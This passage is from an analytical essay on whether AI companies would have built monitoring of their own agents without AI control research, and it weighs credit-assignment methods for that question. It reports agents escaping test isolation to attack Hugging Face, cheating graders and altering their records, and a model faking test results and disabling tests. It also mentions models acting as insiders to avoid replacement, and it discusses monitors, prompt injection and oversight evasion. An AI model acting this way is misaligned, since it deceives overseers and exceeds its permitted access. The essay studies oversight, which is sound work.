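### Organisations less exposed to control research

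Google's cloud security office advises businesses on security and does not specialise in scheming models. In June 2025, its newsletter, *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, set out three principles for AI agents: they should have clearly identified human controllers, limited powers, and actions that people can observe through logs (Chuvakin, 2025). Chuvakin said that security leaders are often surprised by how much a 1980s-style control such as least privilege helps with agents. He also recommended combining fixed rules that block forbidden actions with AI models that work as security analysts.

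That covers several parts of current practice, a year before Google DeepMind's roadmap, but Chuvakin had different threats in mind. He used "rogue actions" to mean unintended behaviour that causes harm and breaks a policy. The causes he listed included the randomness of AI models and the difficulty of matching an agent's actions to what its user wants. He singled out prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. In his example, a user asks an agent to set up a virtual machine, an attacker's instructions make the agent try to delete every database instead, and a fixed rule blocks the deletion.

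Chuvakin was therefore worried about outside attackers and faulty agents. He did not discuss an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing from its monitor. By contrast, the roadmap assumes for planning purposes that a powerful agent could be misaligned and actively try to evade oversight, as Axios reported. Journalists also called these agents "rogue", so a historian searching for the word would find both documents and could easily miss the difference.

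Google's cloud office is an imperfect comparison because it belongs to the same company as Google DeepMind, whose researchers also wrote about control in 2025. If its security advisers still did not mention deliberate evasion, that is some evidence that the idea did not readily occur to them. The evidence is modest because the newsletter was for businesses, and prompt injection was a more immediate problem for them than scheming.

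Exabeam, a security vendor, came closer. It sells software that detects insider threats with behaviour profiles of the kind Denning proposed in 1987. In *Exabeam*, a Computer Weekly interview from later in 2025, the company's chief AI and product officer, Steve Wilson, urged companies to treat AI agents as insider threats. He wanted to apply the same method to agents, which might malfunction or come under an attacker's control. He also complained that Claude had said it tested code when it had not, and had disabled tests so that they would appear to pass.

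Wilson's example supports the "anyway" claim less strongly than it would if he had reached this view entirely from security work. He told Computer Weekly that part of an Anthropic safety report from that June had helped send him "down this path". He quoted a passage about models that turned to malicious insider behaviour in tests when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. He also had a commercial interest, since his company's software would do the monitoring.

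Still, those were tests of the model, not of safeguards. If Redwood had studied something else, Anthropic might well have run the same tests, and Wilson would have read about them. His case suggests that the idea of the AI insider could have spread without control research, but perhaps not without AI safety research.

However, the monitoring might have taken a different form. Wilson thought AI could be part of the answer, but warned that using one AI to check everything another does might double the cost and slow the work badly. He preferred behaviour profiles, so a vendor's system might have relied less on models reading each agent's work. The two approaches overlap, though, because Google DeepMind's prototype also picks up patterns of behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*.

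Wilson's account of timing is less helpful. He said agents were a growing worry for security teams but not yet the main one, because many organisations had only begun to use them. Security teams had first tried to keep much of this technology off their networks, but gave way in 2025 because the rest of the business was pressing ahead with it. AI companies had capable agents before most of their customers, so their security teams would have met the problem earlier.

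It is also hard to isolate the effect of control researchers by comparing AI companies, because a company that worries about misaligned models is more likely both to employ such researchers and to monitor its agents. Anthropic did both, and it might have built a monitor even without the researchers.

We would learn more from comparing two companies that were equally worried about their models but had different amounts of contact with control research. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest. CSET had found OpenAI less interested in control, yet IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported on 20 March that OpenAI was monitoring coding agents across its standard internal deployments. The system reviewed each session after it ended, looking for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intentions or with the company's security and compliance rules. Those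 criteria could have come from either control research or security engineering.

Anthropic had begun similar reviews about ten months before that article. OpenAI may have started long before it told anyone, so this does not show that it was ten months behind. OpenAI also had some contact with control research, and its staff spoke about their work at a control conference that April. Still, the comparison suggests that a company could reach much the same practice with less help from control researchers.

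Banks and software companies that used many coding agents but employed no AI safety researchers would make better comparison groups. A dated monitoring design from one of them, made before mid-2025 to catch deliberate concealment by the model, would support the "anyway" claim more than any number of later articles about AI insiders.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented alternative trigger for monitoring came in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

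Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scoring.

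OpenAI says that before the incident, its monitors that read models' written reasoning covered many of its most advanced training runs and a "significant majority" of internal coding work, but they did not run on the tests involved. OpenAI had also left out several protections that it gives customers, partly to measure what the models could do without them.

OpenAI says in its technical report that an ordinary security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 19 July, another security alert led to the investigation that uncovered the attack, and OpenAI began stopping the tests.

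These alerts support both sides of the dispute. Familiar kinds of security tools detected the agents about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, without any theory of scheming. But the people who received the June alert did not treat the agents as intruders who had to be stopped. Another internal team missed the warning signs too. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that this team had seen models reaching the internet in late May.

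OpenAI then extended its monitoring and now requires monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also monitors all other tool use by models in the class of its next system, Astra. Staff receive serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out real danger within 30 minutes. OpenAI gave Astra's abilities as a separate reason for strengthening its safeguards, so even these changes had more than one cause.

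OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors' recall using what it learned from the incident, so they should do well on that case. METR did not check this claim or assess the planned fixes, which were outside the agreed scope of its investigation.

OpenAI had described its system for monitoring coding agents four months before the incident, so the incident cannot explain why that monitoring began. Google DeepMind's roadmap and prototype also came before the incident. It could explain why OpenAI extended its monitoring to other kinds of work and made staff respond faster.

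It also supports the claim that monitoring would have been built anyway, because it would have given any AI company that still had no monitoring in August 2026 an excellent reason to start. Some of the agents had altered parts of their own records because they thought the scorer would check them. A security team that learned this would have had to consider that agents might deliberately mislead their overseers, even if it had never read about scheming.

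Such a lesson was unlikely to come only from OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also cites incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which models under test reached other companies' systems. Without control research, one of these incidents would probably have prompted new safeguards by late 2026.

Even so, OpenAI's response doesn't clearly show a company learning from experience alone. OpenAI could study the incident quickly because it already had monitors to run on the old records. One of the three outside investigators was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, and OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis. A company without those resources might have taken longer to reach the same conclusions, or might only have isolated its tests more tightly.

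### Laws and commercial costs

New laws could also have pushed companies to monitor their agents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, commits its signatories to assessing and reducing systemic risks. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that neither the law nor the code defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

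The California law, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires developers to send a state office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This gives companies a reason to study how they use their own agents, and monitoring records would help. But this is a duty to report, and a company could send in a summary of a poor assessment.

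Carlucci and colleagues built a model of a typical AI company from published material and looked for gaps. They found fairly detailed information on monitoring, access limits and isolated test environments, but none on who carries out the catastrophic-risk assessments or writes the quarterly summaries. Companies may have people for both jobs without saying so, but if these laws had driven the monitoring, we would expect companies to have explained most clearly what the laws cover. The pattern suggests that monitoring did not begin mainly as a way to comply with the law.

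European rules may also miss the most relevant models. The Next Web reports that the rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Laws better explain why companies publish risk reports than why they monitor their agents.

Commercial motives are stronger, because a company can lose a customer if its coding agent deletes the customer's data. Chuvakin's hypothetical example of a deletion shows that Google's security advisers had this kind of damage in mind by June 2025. OpenAI sells a coding agent, Codex, with an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks actions that need special permission and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests, OpenAI later ran auto-review on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

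This is some of the best evidence that monitoring would have been built anyway. A company that only wanted to sell safe, convenient agents could have built a reviewer that also catches serious misbehaviour, without any theory about agents having hidden aims. OpenAI's developers may still have known about control research.

But OpenAI had not applied this tool to the tests that went wrong. Customers complain when an agent damages their work, so a company has a clear reason to protect them. Researchers testing a model's abilities may see the same protection as an obstacle. Commercial motives could therefore have produced good monitoring for products and everyday coding while leaving research unmonitored. After July 2026 the consequences of that gap were clearer, and OpenAI acknowledged significant expense and delays to its research.

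### The order of events

Comparing the dates of the possible triggers with the dates of the companies' actions rules out some explanations. The companies' dates are often when they described a system, so the work may have started earlier.

| Date | Possible influence | What companies did or described |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Concern about theft of model weights | Anthropic recommends two-party control |
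| December 2023 | Redwood's first paper on control | |
| About May 2025 | | Anthropic uses a model to review its internal coding agents' work |
| June 2025 | Concern about prompt injection and faulty agents | Google's cloud security office recommends limits, logs and AI security analysts |
| July 2025 | Final EU code of practice | |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | |
| October 2025 | | Anthropic publishes its pilot sabotage risk report |
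| March 2026 | | OpenAI describes its monitor for coding agents; METR tests Anthropic's monitoring |
| April 2026 | Rapid growth in the number of internal agents | Anthropic's security team starts directing a company-wide effort |
| June 2026 | | Google DeepMind publishes its roadmap and describes a prototype |
| July 2026 | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
| August 2026 | Reports on the incident; Anthropic's own incidents | OpenAI extends monitoring to more research; Anthropic describes live blocking in its tests |

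Anthropic's automated review came before every law and major incident in the table, which is strong evidence that none of them prompted it. The review could still have been a response to small internal accidents, which companies rarely announce.

Companies can also see laws coming, unlike surprise incidents. Drafts of the European code were circulating by late 2024, so a company might have started preparing before the final version appeared. Nobody at OpenAI could have prepared in March 2026 for the particular attack its agents carried out in July.

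Redwood's paper and the arrival of useful coding agents both came early enough to have influenced all the automated monitoring in the table. Anthropic's early start is better evidence that control research deserves credit than Google DeepMind's later start, because by June 2026 there were many more ordinary reasons to monitor agents.

### What security staff expected

The "anyway" claim also depends on what security staff at AI companies were planning before the incidents. In 2025 Shlegeris wrote that the security staff he spoke with often seemed not to anticipate what an insider threat from AI would be like. He said they tended to imagine treating agents as outsiders who would work through a few tightly restricted tools.

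Shlegeris was drawing on how differently companies handle customers and employees. A cloud company has far too many customers to supervise individually, so it builds automated barriers that should hold whatever a customer does. Engineers need wider access, so the company relies on colleagues to approve their code and sensitive commands. Shlegeris expected agents to be as numerous as customers and have access as wide as engineers'. He thought security teams were doing too little to prepare for this, though he admitted he might be wrong about how much access agents would need.

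If he was right, the companies' security teams would probably have built today's monitoring later, or built something different. But he leads an organisation whose work is more valuable if security teams have missed something. He also did not say how many people he had spoken to, or at which companies, so readers cannot tell how typical they were.

Some people who replied online doubted his solution more than his observation. A reader with a background in corporate IT said security staff do take the difference between insiders and outsiders seriously. Large organisations already stop administrators from controlling the logs of their own work. The reader thought companies could draw a firm line between the machines that run a model and the tools it uses, and investigate anything that crossed it.

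Another reply was that companies would restrict agents for ordinary business reasons. Software companies could work faster if every developer had full access to the live database, but most do not allow it. Companies might have even more reason to divide up permissions among agents, since every copy of a model may share the same fault. Flynn's argument for permissions that follow the agent's task also supports this view.

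These replies make a good case that access limits would have come anyway, but a weaker case that the adversarial threat model would have. One person argued that it is safest to treat an opaque model as already compromised, which applies a standard security assumption to the model itself. Another insisted that AI is a tool like any other automation and that calling it an insider misunderstands IT. The second reply somewhat supports Shlegeris, because someone who thinks this way is unlikely to plan for a model that hides its aims.

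None of the people who replied claimed to work in security at an AI company, and all of them had just read his argument. Their replies can show which objections occur to technically minded readers, but not what the companies' security departments were planning.

The Hugging Face incident supports part of Shlegeris's concern. OpenAI had treated the agents in those tests roughly as outsiders, giving them restricted tools inside an isolated environment, and the barriers failed. But his main argument was that agents need wide access to do useful work, and these agents were not supposed to have wide access. A security engineer could reasonably respond by building better barriers, which OpenAI also did.

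### Which parts would have come anyway

The testable version of the "anyway" claim seems more likely true than false. By June 2026, coding agents were common at AI companies, accidents had given staff a reason to check the agents' work, and abuse teams already had models that could read it. Two leading companies could plausibly have used those models to monitor the agents without help from control research. The answer is less clear for some of the eight parts.

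| Part | Without control research | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Likely anyway | Google's cloud security office and Exabeam both wanted records of what agents do |
| Access limits | Likely anyway | Least privilege and ordinary business caution point the same way |
| Automated review | Likely anyway, but probably later at Anthropic | Products needed similar reviewers, but Anthropic started before the public triggers |
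| Human escalation | Likely anyway | Any useful alert needs someone to receive it |
| Threat model that includes the company's own model | Likely later | Incidents in 2026 would have taught much of the lesson |
| Performance measures | Coverage and response time likely anyway; recall for sabotage uncertain | Accidents supply examples of mistakes, but few of deliberate sabotage |
| Adversarial testing | Likely anyway for barriers; uncertain for monitors | Security teams already attacked their own systems, but seldom played the model |
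| Published risk reports | Likely anyway in some form | Company policies and new laws both encouraged them |

The date matters most for automated review. Anthropic might have waited until its agents caused more trouble, or until a product team had built a reviewer it could reuse. Quantifying that delay requires further assumptions.

Companies would probably have adopted the adversarial threat model once agents started to evade restrictions in ways that companies could not ignore. OpenAI's March description shows that at least one company was looking for some of this behaviour before the July attack. A threat model based only on experience might have focused on failures that companies had already seen, such as cheating on tests and getting around network limits. An agent that behaves well for months and then sabotages research leaves no early incidents to learn from, so a company would have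 needed some other reason to plan for it.

The same problem affects recall. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could improve its monitors' recall for the behaviour it had found in its records. But accidents and commercial pressure gave security teams little reason to invent examples of sabotage that had never happened.

Companies' monitors might have faced adversarial testing even without AI control research. Regulators and customers increasingly want outsiders to check AI companies' claims, and Charnock and colleagues cite onsite inspections in banking and nuclear power as precedents. They also report that, after the summer's incidents, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting outside evaluators. An inspector with such access might eventually have tried to fool a company's monitor, but METR had already done so at Anthropic in March, months before those commitments.

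## Dividing the credit

Two historians could agree on every fact about how companies came to monitor their agents and still divide the credit differently, because they use different rules for assigning it. The scores, rates and probabilities below are invented to illustrate these rules.

### But-for credit

But-for credit puts a number on counterfactual credit:

but-for credit of A = value with everyone − value with everyone except A

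As an invented example, suppose we score a company's monitoring out of 100. With neither control research nor security engineering, it scores 0. With control research alone, it scores 10, because researchers can describe a good monitor but have few of the tools for running one. With security engineering alone, it scores 60, and with both, it scores 100.

Without control research, the score would fall from 100 to 60, so control research gets a but-for credit of 40. Security engineering gets 90, because the score would fall from 100 to 10 without it.

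These credits add up to 130, although the monitoring is worth only 100. Working separately, the two fields would produce 10 and 60, or 70 in all. The other 30 points exist only because both contributed. Removing either field would lose all 30, so the rule counts them twice.

But-for credits can add up to more than 100 points, which does no harm if someone only wants to know what one field changed. A funder deciding in 2023 whether to pay for control research should care about that field's 40 points, whatever the total. The main problem with but-for credit is that people easily mistake it for a share. Someone who reads the 40 points as "40% of the credit" will assume that security engineering gets the other 60%, but the same rule gives it 90 points.

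But-for credit also depends on what we remove. If Redwood alone had chosen another subject, other researchers might have done much of the same work, and the score might have fallen only to 85. Redwood's but-for credit would then be 15, while the credit of control research as a whole would still be 40.

### The Shapley value

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that always divides the whole value and no more. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and give each of them credit for whatever they add on arrival. Then average over every possible order. With two contributors, A and B, and a value of 0 when neither is present, this gives:

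Shapley credit of A = ½ × (value of A alone) + ½ × (value of both − value of B alone)

For the same invented scores, the steps are:

| Order of arrival | Control research adds | Security engineering adds |
|---|---|---|
| Control research first | 10 − 0 = 10 | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Security engineering first | 100 − 60 = 40 | 60 − 0 = 60 |
| Average | 25 | 75 |

The credits now add up to 100. Each field keeps what it could have produced alone, and they split the 30 joint points equally.

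These orders are hypothetical. Security engineering actually came decades before control research, and someone who used only that order would give security engineering 60 points and control research 40. That seems unfair to security engineering, because that method gives all the joint points to whichever field came last.

The Shapley value requires a score for every combination of contributors, including some that nobody has seen. No AI company has had control researchers but no security staff, so the score of 10 for that combination is a guess. If we guess 30 instead, control research's credit rises from 25 to 35.

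A more serious fault is that the result depends on what we list as contributors. Suppose that a historian lists computer security and abuse detection separately, that the 60 points require both, and that adding only one of them to control research achieves nothing extra. Control research then adds 10 points if it is added first or second and 40 if it is added last, for an average of 20. Computer security and abuse detection get 40 each. Changing only the list has raised the security side's total from 75 to 80 and lowered control research's credit from 25 to 20.

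### When either would have been enough

Both rules so far assume that the two fields together achieve more than either does alone. For some parts of the practice, though, either field might have been enough by itself. In such cases of overdetermination, the but-for rule gives neither field credit for a monitor that exists, because if either field were removed, the other would still have gotten the monitor built.

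Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way round this. They count how many other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on a given contributor:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of changes needed. If a candidate wins a vote by 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. A contributor who was not a cause has a degree of 0.

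Now suppose that at an invented company, either field alone would have produced a monitor. The monitor depends on control research only once we remove security engineering. That is one change, so control research has a degree of 1/2. By the same reasoning, so does security engineering.

Degrees of responsibility are not shares, so they need not add up to 1 as these halves do. The degrees of the six voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6. The rule can also give the same degree to contributors whose roles differ. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes a three-player case in which player 3 can be responsible for an outcome together with either player 1 or player 2. All three have a degree of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs.

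For monitoring, player 3 might be a security department, and players 1 and 2 might be two research groups, either of which could have supplied the idea. If building the monitor requires the department and at least one of the groups, the Shapley value gives the department two-thirds of the credit and each group one-sixth. This split seems to describe the case better, because only the department was indispensable.

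The main fault of the degree of responsibility is that it depends on how we describe the events. Chockler and Halpern use an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a simple model that includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, each has a degree of 1/2. In a more detailed model that also includes whose rock hit, Billy's degree is 0, and Suzy's is either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we allow the possibility that Billy, who never misses, throws and misses.

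A similar choice arises at Anthropic. Suppose control researchers started the automated review in 2025, and security staff would have started one in 2026. A model that includes only the two fields' abilities gives each field half of the responsibility for the start. A model that also includes who actually started the review gives control research all or half of the responsibility, and security engineering none. The second model is better for deciding who caused the start, but it should apply only to that decision, because security engineering also supplied methods that the finished system used.

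In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) says that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people assign responsibility. But this measure leaves out some of people's biases. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) notes that our judgements about causes depend on what we consider normal. Protecting a company's systems is a security team's normal job, so observers may overlook the team's part and credit AI control research, which is new and unusual.

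A historian who is unsure which description is true can average over the possibilities, as Chockler and Halpern do to define a "degree of blame". In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose a historian thinks there is a 50% chance that either field alone would have been enough to produce the monitor, a 30% chance that the monitor depended on control research, and a 20% chance that control research played no part. Control research's expected degree of responsibility is then 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.55. These probabilities are invented. In a real case, the historian would have to defend their probabilities with evidence from process tracing.

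### Time advance

When a company would have built a monitor sooner or later, the natural measure is control research's time advance:

time advance = average wait without the contribution − average wait with it

In the simplest model, a company without a monitor has the same chance of adopting one in every short period. If the rate is r per year, the average wait is 1/r years. Suppose, again as an invented example, that the rate is 0.5 without control research and 1 with it. The average wait is then 2 years without the research and 1 year with it, so the research brings adoption forward by an average of 12 months.

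Now suppose that a serious incident after one year frightens every company that still has no monitor, and raises both rates to 4. The average wait becomes:

average wait = (1 − e^(−r)) / r + e^(−r) / 4

The first term is the average time spent waiting before the incident. In the second, e^(−r) is the chance that the company still has no monitor after a year, and 1/4 is the average further wait in years.

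| | Without control research | With control research |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate before the incident | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average wait during the first year | 0.79 years | 0.63 years |
| Chance of still having no monitor after a year | 61% | 37% |
| Average further wait in that case | 0.25 years | 0.25 years |
| Average total wait | 0.94 years | 0.72 years |

With the incident, control research brings monitoring forward by about 2.6 months, down from 12. Most of the original 12 months came from long delays that control research made less likely. Without an incident, the chance that a company would still have no monitor after three years is 22% without control research and 5% with it. The incident cuts nearly all these delays short, so control research no longer gets credit for preventing them.

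The time advance also depends on when the incident happens. If it came after two years instead of one, the advance would be about 5.5 months, because control research would have had longer to make a difference before the incident gave everyone a reason to act.

The smaller figure measures what the researchers' work changed in the world that actually followed, though it can seem unfair to them because they did the same work in either case. It shouldn't be used to judge a funder's decision, because the funder could not know whether an incident would happen. A funder who saw an even chance of an incident after one year should have expected an advance of about 7.3 months, halfway between 12 and 2.6.

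The main fault of time advance is that it measures only dates. If a company would have built a worse monitor without control research, or one that looked only for accidents, the number of months leaves out that difference. The rates also can't be measured at a single company, because it adopts monitoring only once. They probably weren't constant either, since companies had more reason to monitor their agents as the agents did more work.

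### Why a few months can matter

The value of a 2.6-month advance depends on what agents do during those months. In a slow-moving field, the advance would probably be trivial. But suppose the amount of work agents do doubles every four months, another invented figure. Then 2.6 months without monitoring would leave eight times as much work unchecked if the gap came a year later.

The kind of harm agents can do may also change. In early 2026, METR expected that rogue deployments could become substantially harder to shut down within months. If so, a short delay could mean that a company first discovers the problem when it can no longer easily stop the agents.

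Companies also need time to find flaws in their monitors. Anthropic had been using automated review for about ten months when METR's researcher found new weaknesses in its monitoring. A company that starts three months late has three months less to find and fix such problems before it has to monitor a more capable model.

But starting monitoring earlier prevents little harm if agents can do little damage at the time, and a company that starts late may catch up by copying what others have learned. A historian should therefore report when the extra months of monitoring came as well as how many there were.

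### Two studies, two verdicts

Each of these rules needs a list of contributions, and the choice of what goes on the list can decide the result before any calculation. In the 1960s, two parts of the American government paid for studies of how much practical technology owed to basic research, and the studies reached nearly opposite conclusions.

The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending was worthwhile. Its final report on the question, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, naval mines, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. In each one, teams of scientists and engineers looked for science or technology that its predecessor had not used, then traced it back to the people who had the idea and first tested it. They called each such step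 an "event" and described 710 of them.

The teams usually traced technology back only to about 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. In 98% of the scientific events, the scientists were mainly trying to solve a practical problem. Only one or two of the 710 events came from research done mainly to extend knowledge.

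The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, paid for a study that looked much further back. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, follows five innovations: magnetic ferrites (a class of magnetic materials), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for studying short-lived chemicals). It sorts the key events into "nonmission" research (done with no particular application in mind), mission-oriented research, and development and application. It concludes that all five innovations originated in nonmission research.

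TRACES classed about 70% of its events as nonmission, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), a journal published by an engineers' association. Its history of magnetic ferrites began in 1895. Across the five cases, 70% of the nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

A short time window therefore excludes much more nonmission research than mission-oriented research. Hindsight's own findings suggest the same, since some results of undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon system, while directed research took about nine.

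The window cannot explain the whole disagreement, though. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out that Hindsight's events became much rarer towards the early edge of its 20-year window. A large gap also remains if we cut off the TRACES data 20 years before each innovation, which leaves 30% of the nonmission events and 62% of the mission-oriented events. If every event outside nonmission research follows the mission-oriented pattern, nonmission research falls from 70% of the total to about 53%, still far more than Hindsight found.

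Different definitions probably explain some of the rest. Hindsight's events had to include some testing of the idea, so a discovery that others later built on might not count. TRACES may have erred in the other direction, because a strict reading of research "for a specific application" could put useful, practical work in the nonmission class. The two studies also chose different kinds of cases, and each sponsor had an interest in the answer. TRACES was a direct response to Hindsight's early findings, which had caused a political row.

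Both studies also had to weight the events. Hindsight weighted them all equally, on the grounds that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components were still large and heavy. This is the but-for argument, in which each part looks essential once we imagine removing it. Critics answer that the transistor changed how weapons were built far more than most other events did, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine notes.

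Hindsight's staff also hoped to produce an index of research's value relative to its cost, but did not succeed. One obstacle was that a better weapon was a "synergistic rather than cumulative" result of many advances, so there was no simple way to divide the improvement among them. The 30 joint points in the monitoring example pose the same problem on a small scale.

The final Hindsight report is more careful than its reputation suggests. It warns that the study did not examine the role of basic science, and that people who didn't know wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. Readers who see only the 91% and 9% figures will miss those warnings, and anyone who publishes a single percentage for control research should expect readers to miss the caveats attached to it.

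A historian of AI monitoring would face the same choices, but Hindsight's method, which gave little credit to basic science, would favor control research. The method counts only what a system has that its predecessor lacked. A historian who used it to compare the monitoring of 2026 with the security practice of 2023 would treat logging, access limits and abuse classifiers as background. Most of what remained would be new ideas about the model as an adversary, and control research would get much of the credit for them.

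The longer window used in TRACES would favour security engineering, because it would include the work on confinement from 1973 and on audit records from 1980. It would also include the containment researchers of 2016, who would get some of the credit that a shorter history gives to Redwood. Neither window is simply correct. A historian should choose one before sorting the evidence, then sort it again using the other to see how much the result changes.

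### A reporting template

A useful report on credit should specify the company, the practice, the date, and what it assumes had not happened. For each part of the practice, it should give an estimated range, the evidence for that range, and what would change it. For most parts, the best main measure is how much sooner control research brought them about, because security teams would probably have supplied them eventually. If a part might never have appeared without that research, the report should say so instead of inventing a date.

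A high estimate of how much sooner control research led a company to adopt monitoring can be based on the next event that would probably have forced the company to act. For example, Anthropic was using automated review by about May 2025. If it would otherwise have waited for the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 and taken a month to respond, control research brought the review forward by about 15 months. A low estimate uses the earliest plausible alternative. If an internal accident would have led Anthropic to build the review in May 2025 anyway, control research didn't bring it forward at all.

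The table applies this to Anthropic, the best-documented company, in a scenario with no control research but all other AI safety research. The ranges are rough judgements, and someone with access to internal records could probably narrow them a good deal.

| Part | Months earlier because of control research | Evidence behind the range | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 0 to 2 | Security teams had logged the actions of programs for decades | A record showing that control researchers asked for logs nobody else wanted |
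| Access limits | 0 to 2 | Anthropic recommended two-party control in July 2023 | A limit that makes sense only against a scheming model |
| Automated review | 0 to 15 | It began before the public incidents, at about the time Anthropic had a control team | The first design document or request |
| Human escalation | 0 to 3 | Security teams already investigated alerts, though control researchers did this job at Anthropic | Evidence that the security team had declined the job |
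| Threat model that includes the company's own model | 0 to 10 for agents that openly evade limits; possibly much longer for hidden sabotage | Published by October 2025, but the incidents of summer 2026 would have taught part of the lesson | An earlier threat model by security staff with no contact with control research |
| Performance measures | 0 to 3 for coverage and response time; 6 or more for recall of sabotage | Anthropic reported recall on staged sabotage in February 2026, and accidents supply few such examples | A security team elsewhere that invented similar tests independently |
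| Adversarial testing of monitors | 0 to 12 | METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 and might have done so without control research | METR's reasons for planning the test |
| Published risk reports | 0 to 6 | Company safety policies and new laws already encouraged them | Drafts showing who proposed a report on sabotage |

Adding these ranges together would be misleading because the parts overlap, and the same month may appear in several rows. The rows also don't matter equally, since bringing basic logging forward by two months could be worth more or less than having a sabotage test six months early. Calculating a single share of the credit would require giving each part a weight and justifying it.

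A single document could change a row completely. For example, if one showed that Anthropic's security staff had independently requested automated review in March 2025 because agents had been deleting files, the range for automated review would shrink to almost nothing. The range for recall of sabotage would barely change, because testing a monitor for deleted files doesn't require staged sabotage.
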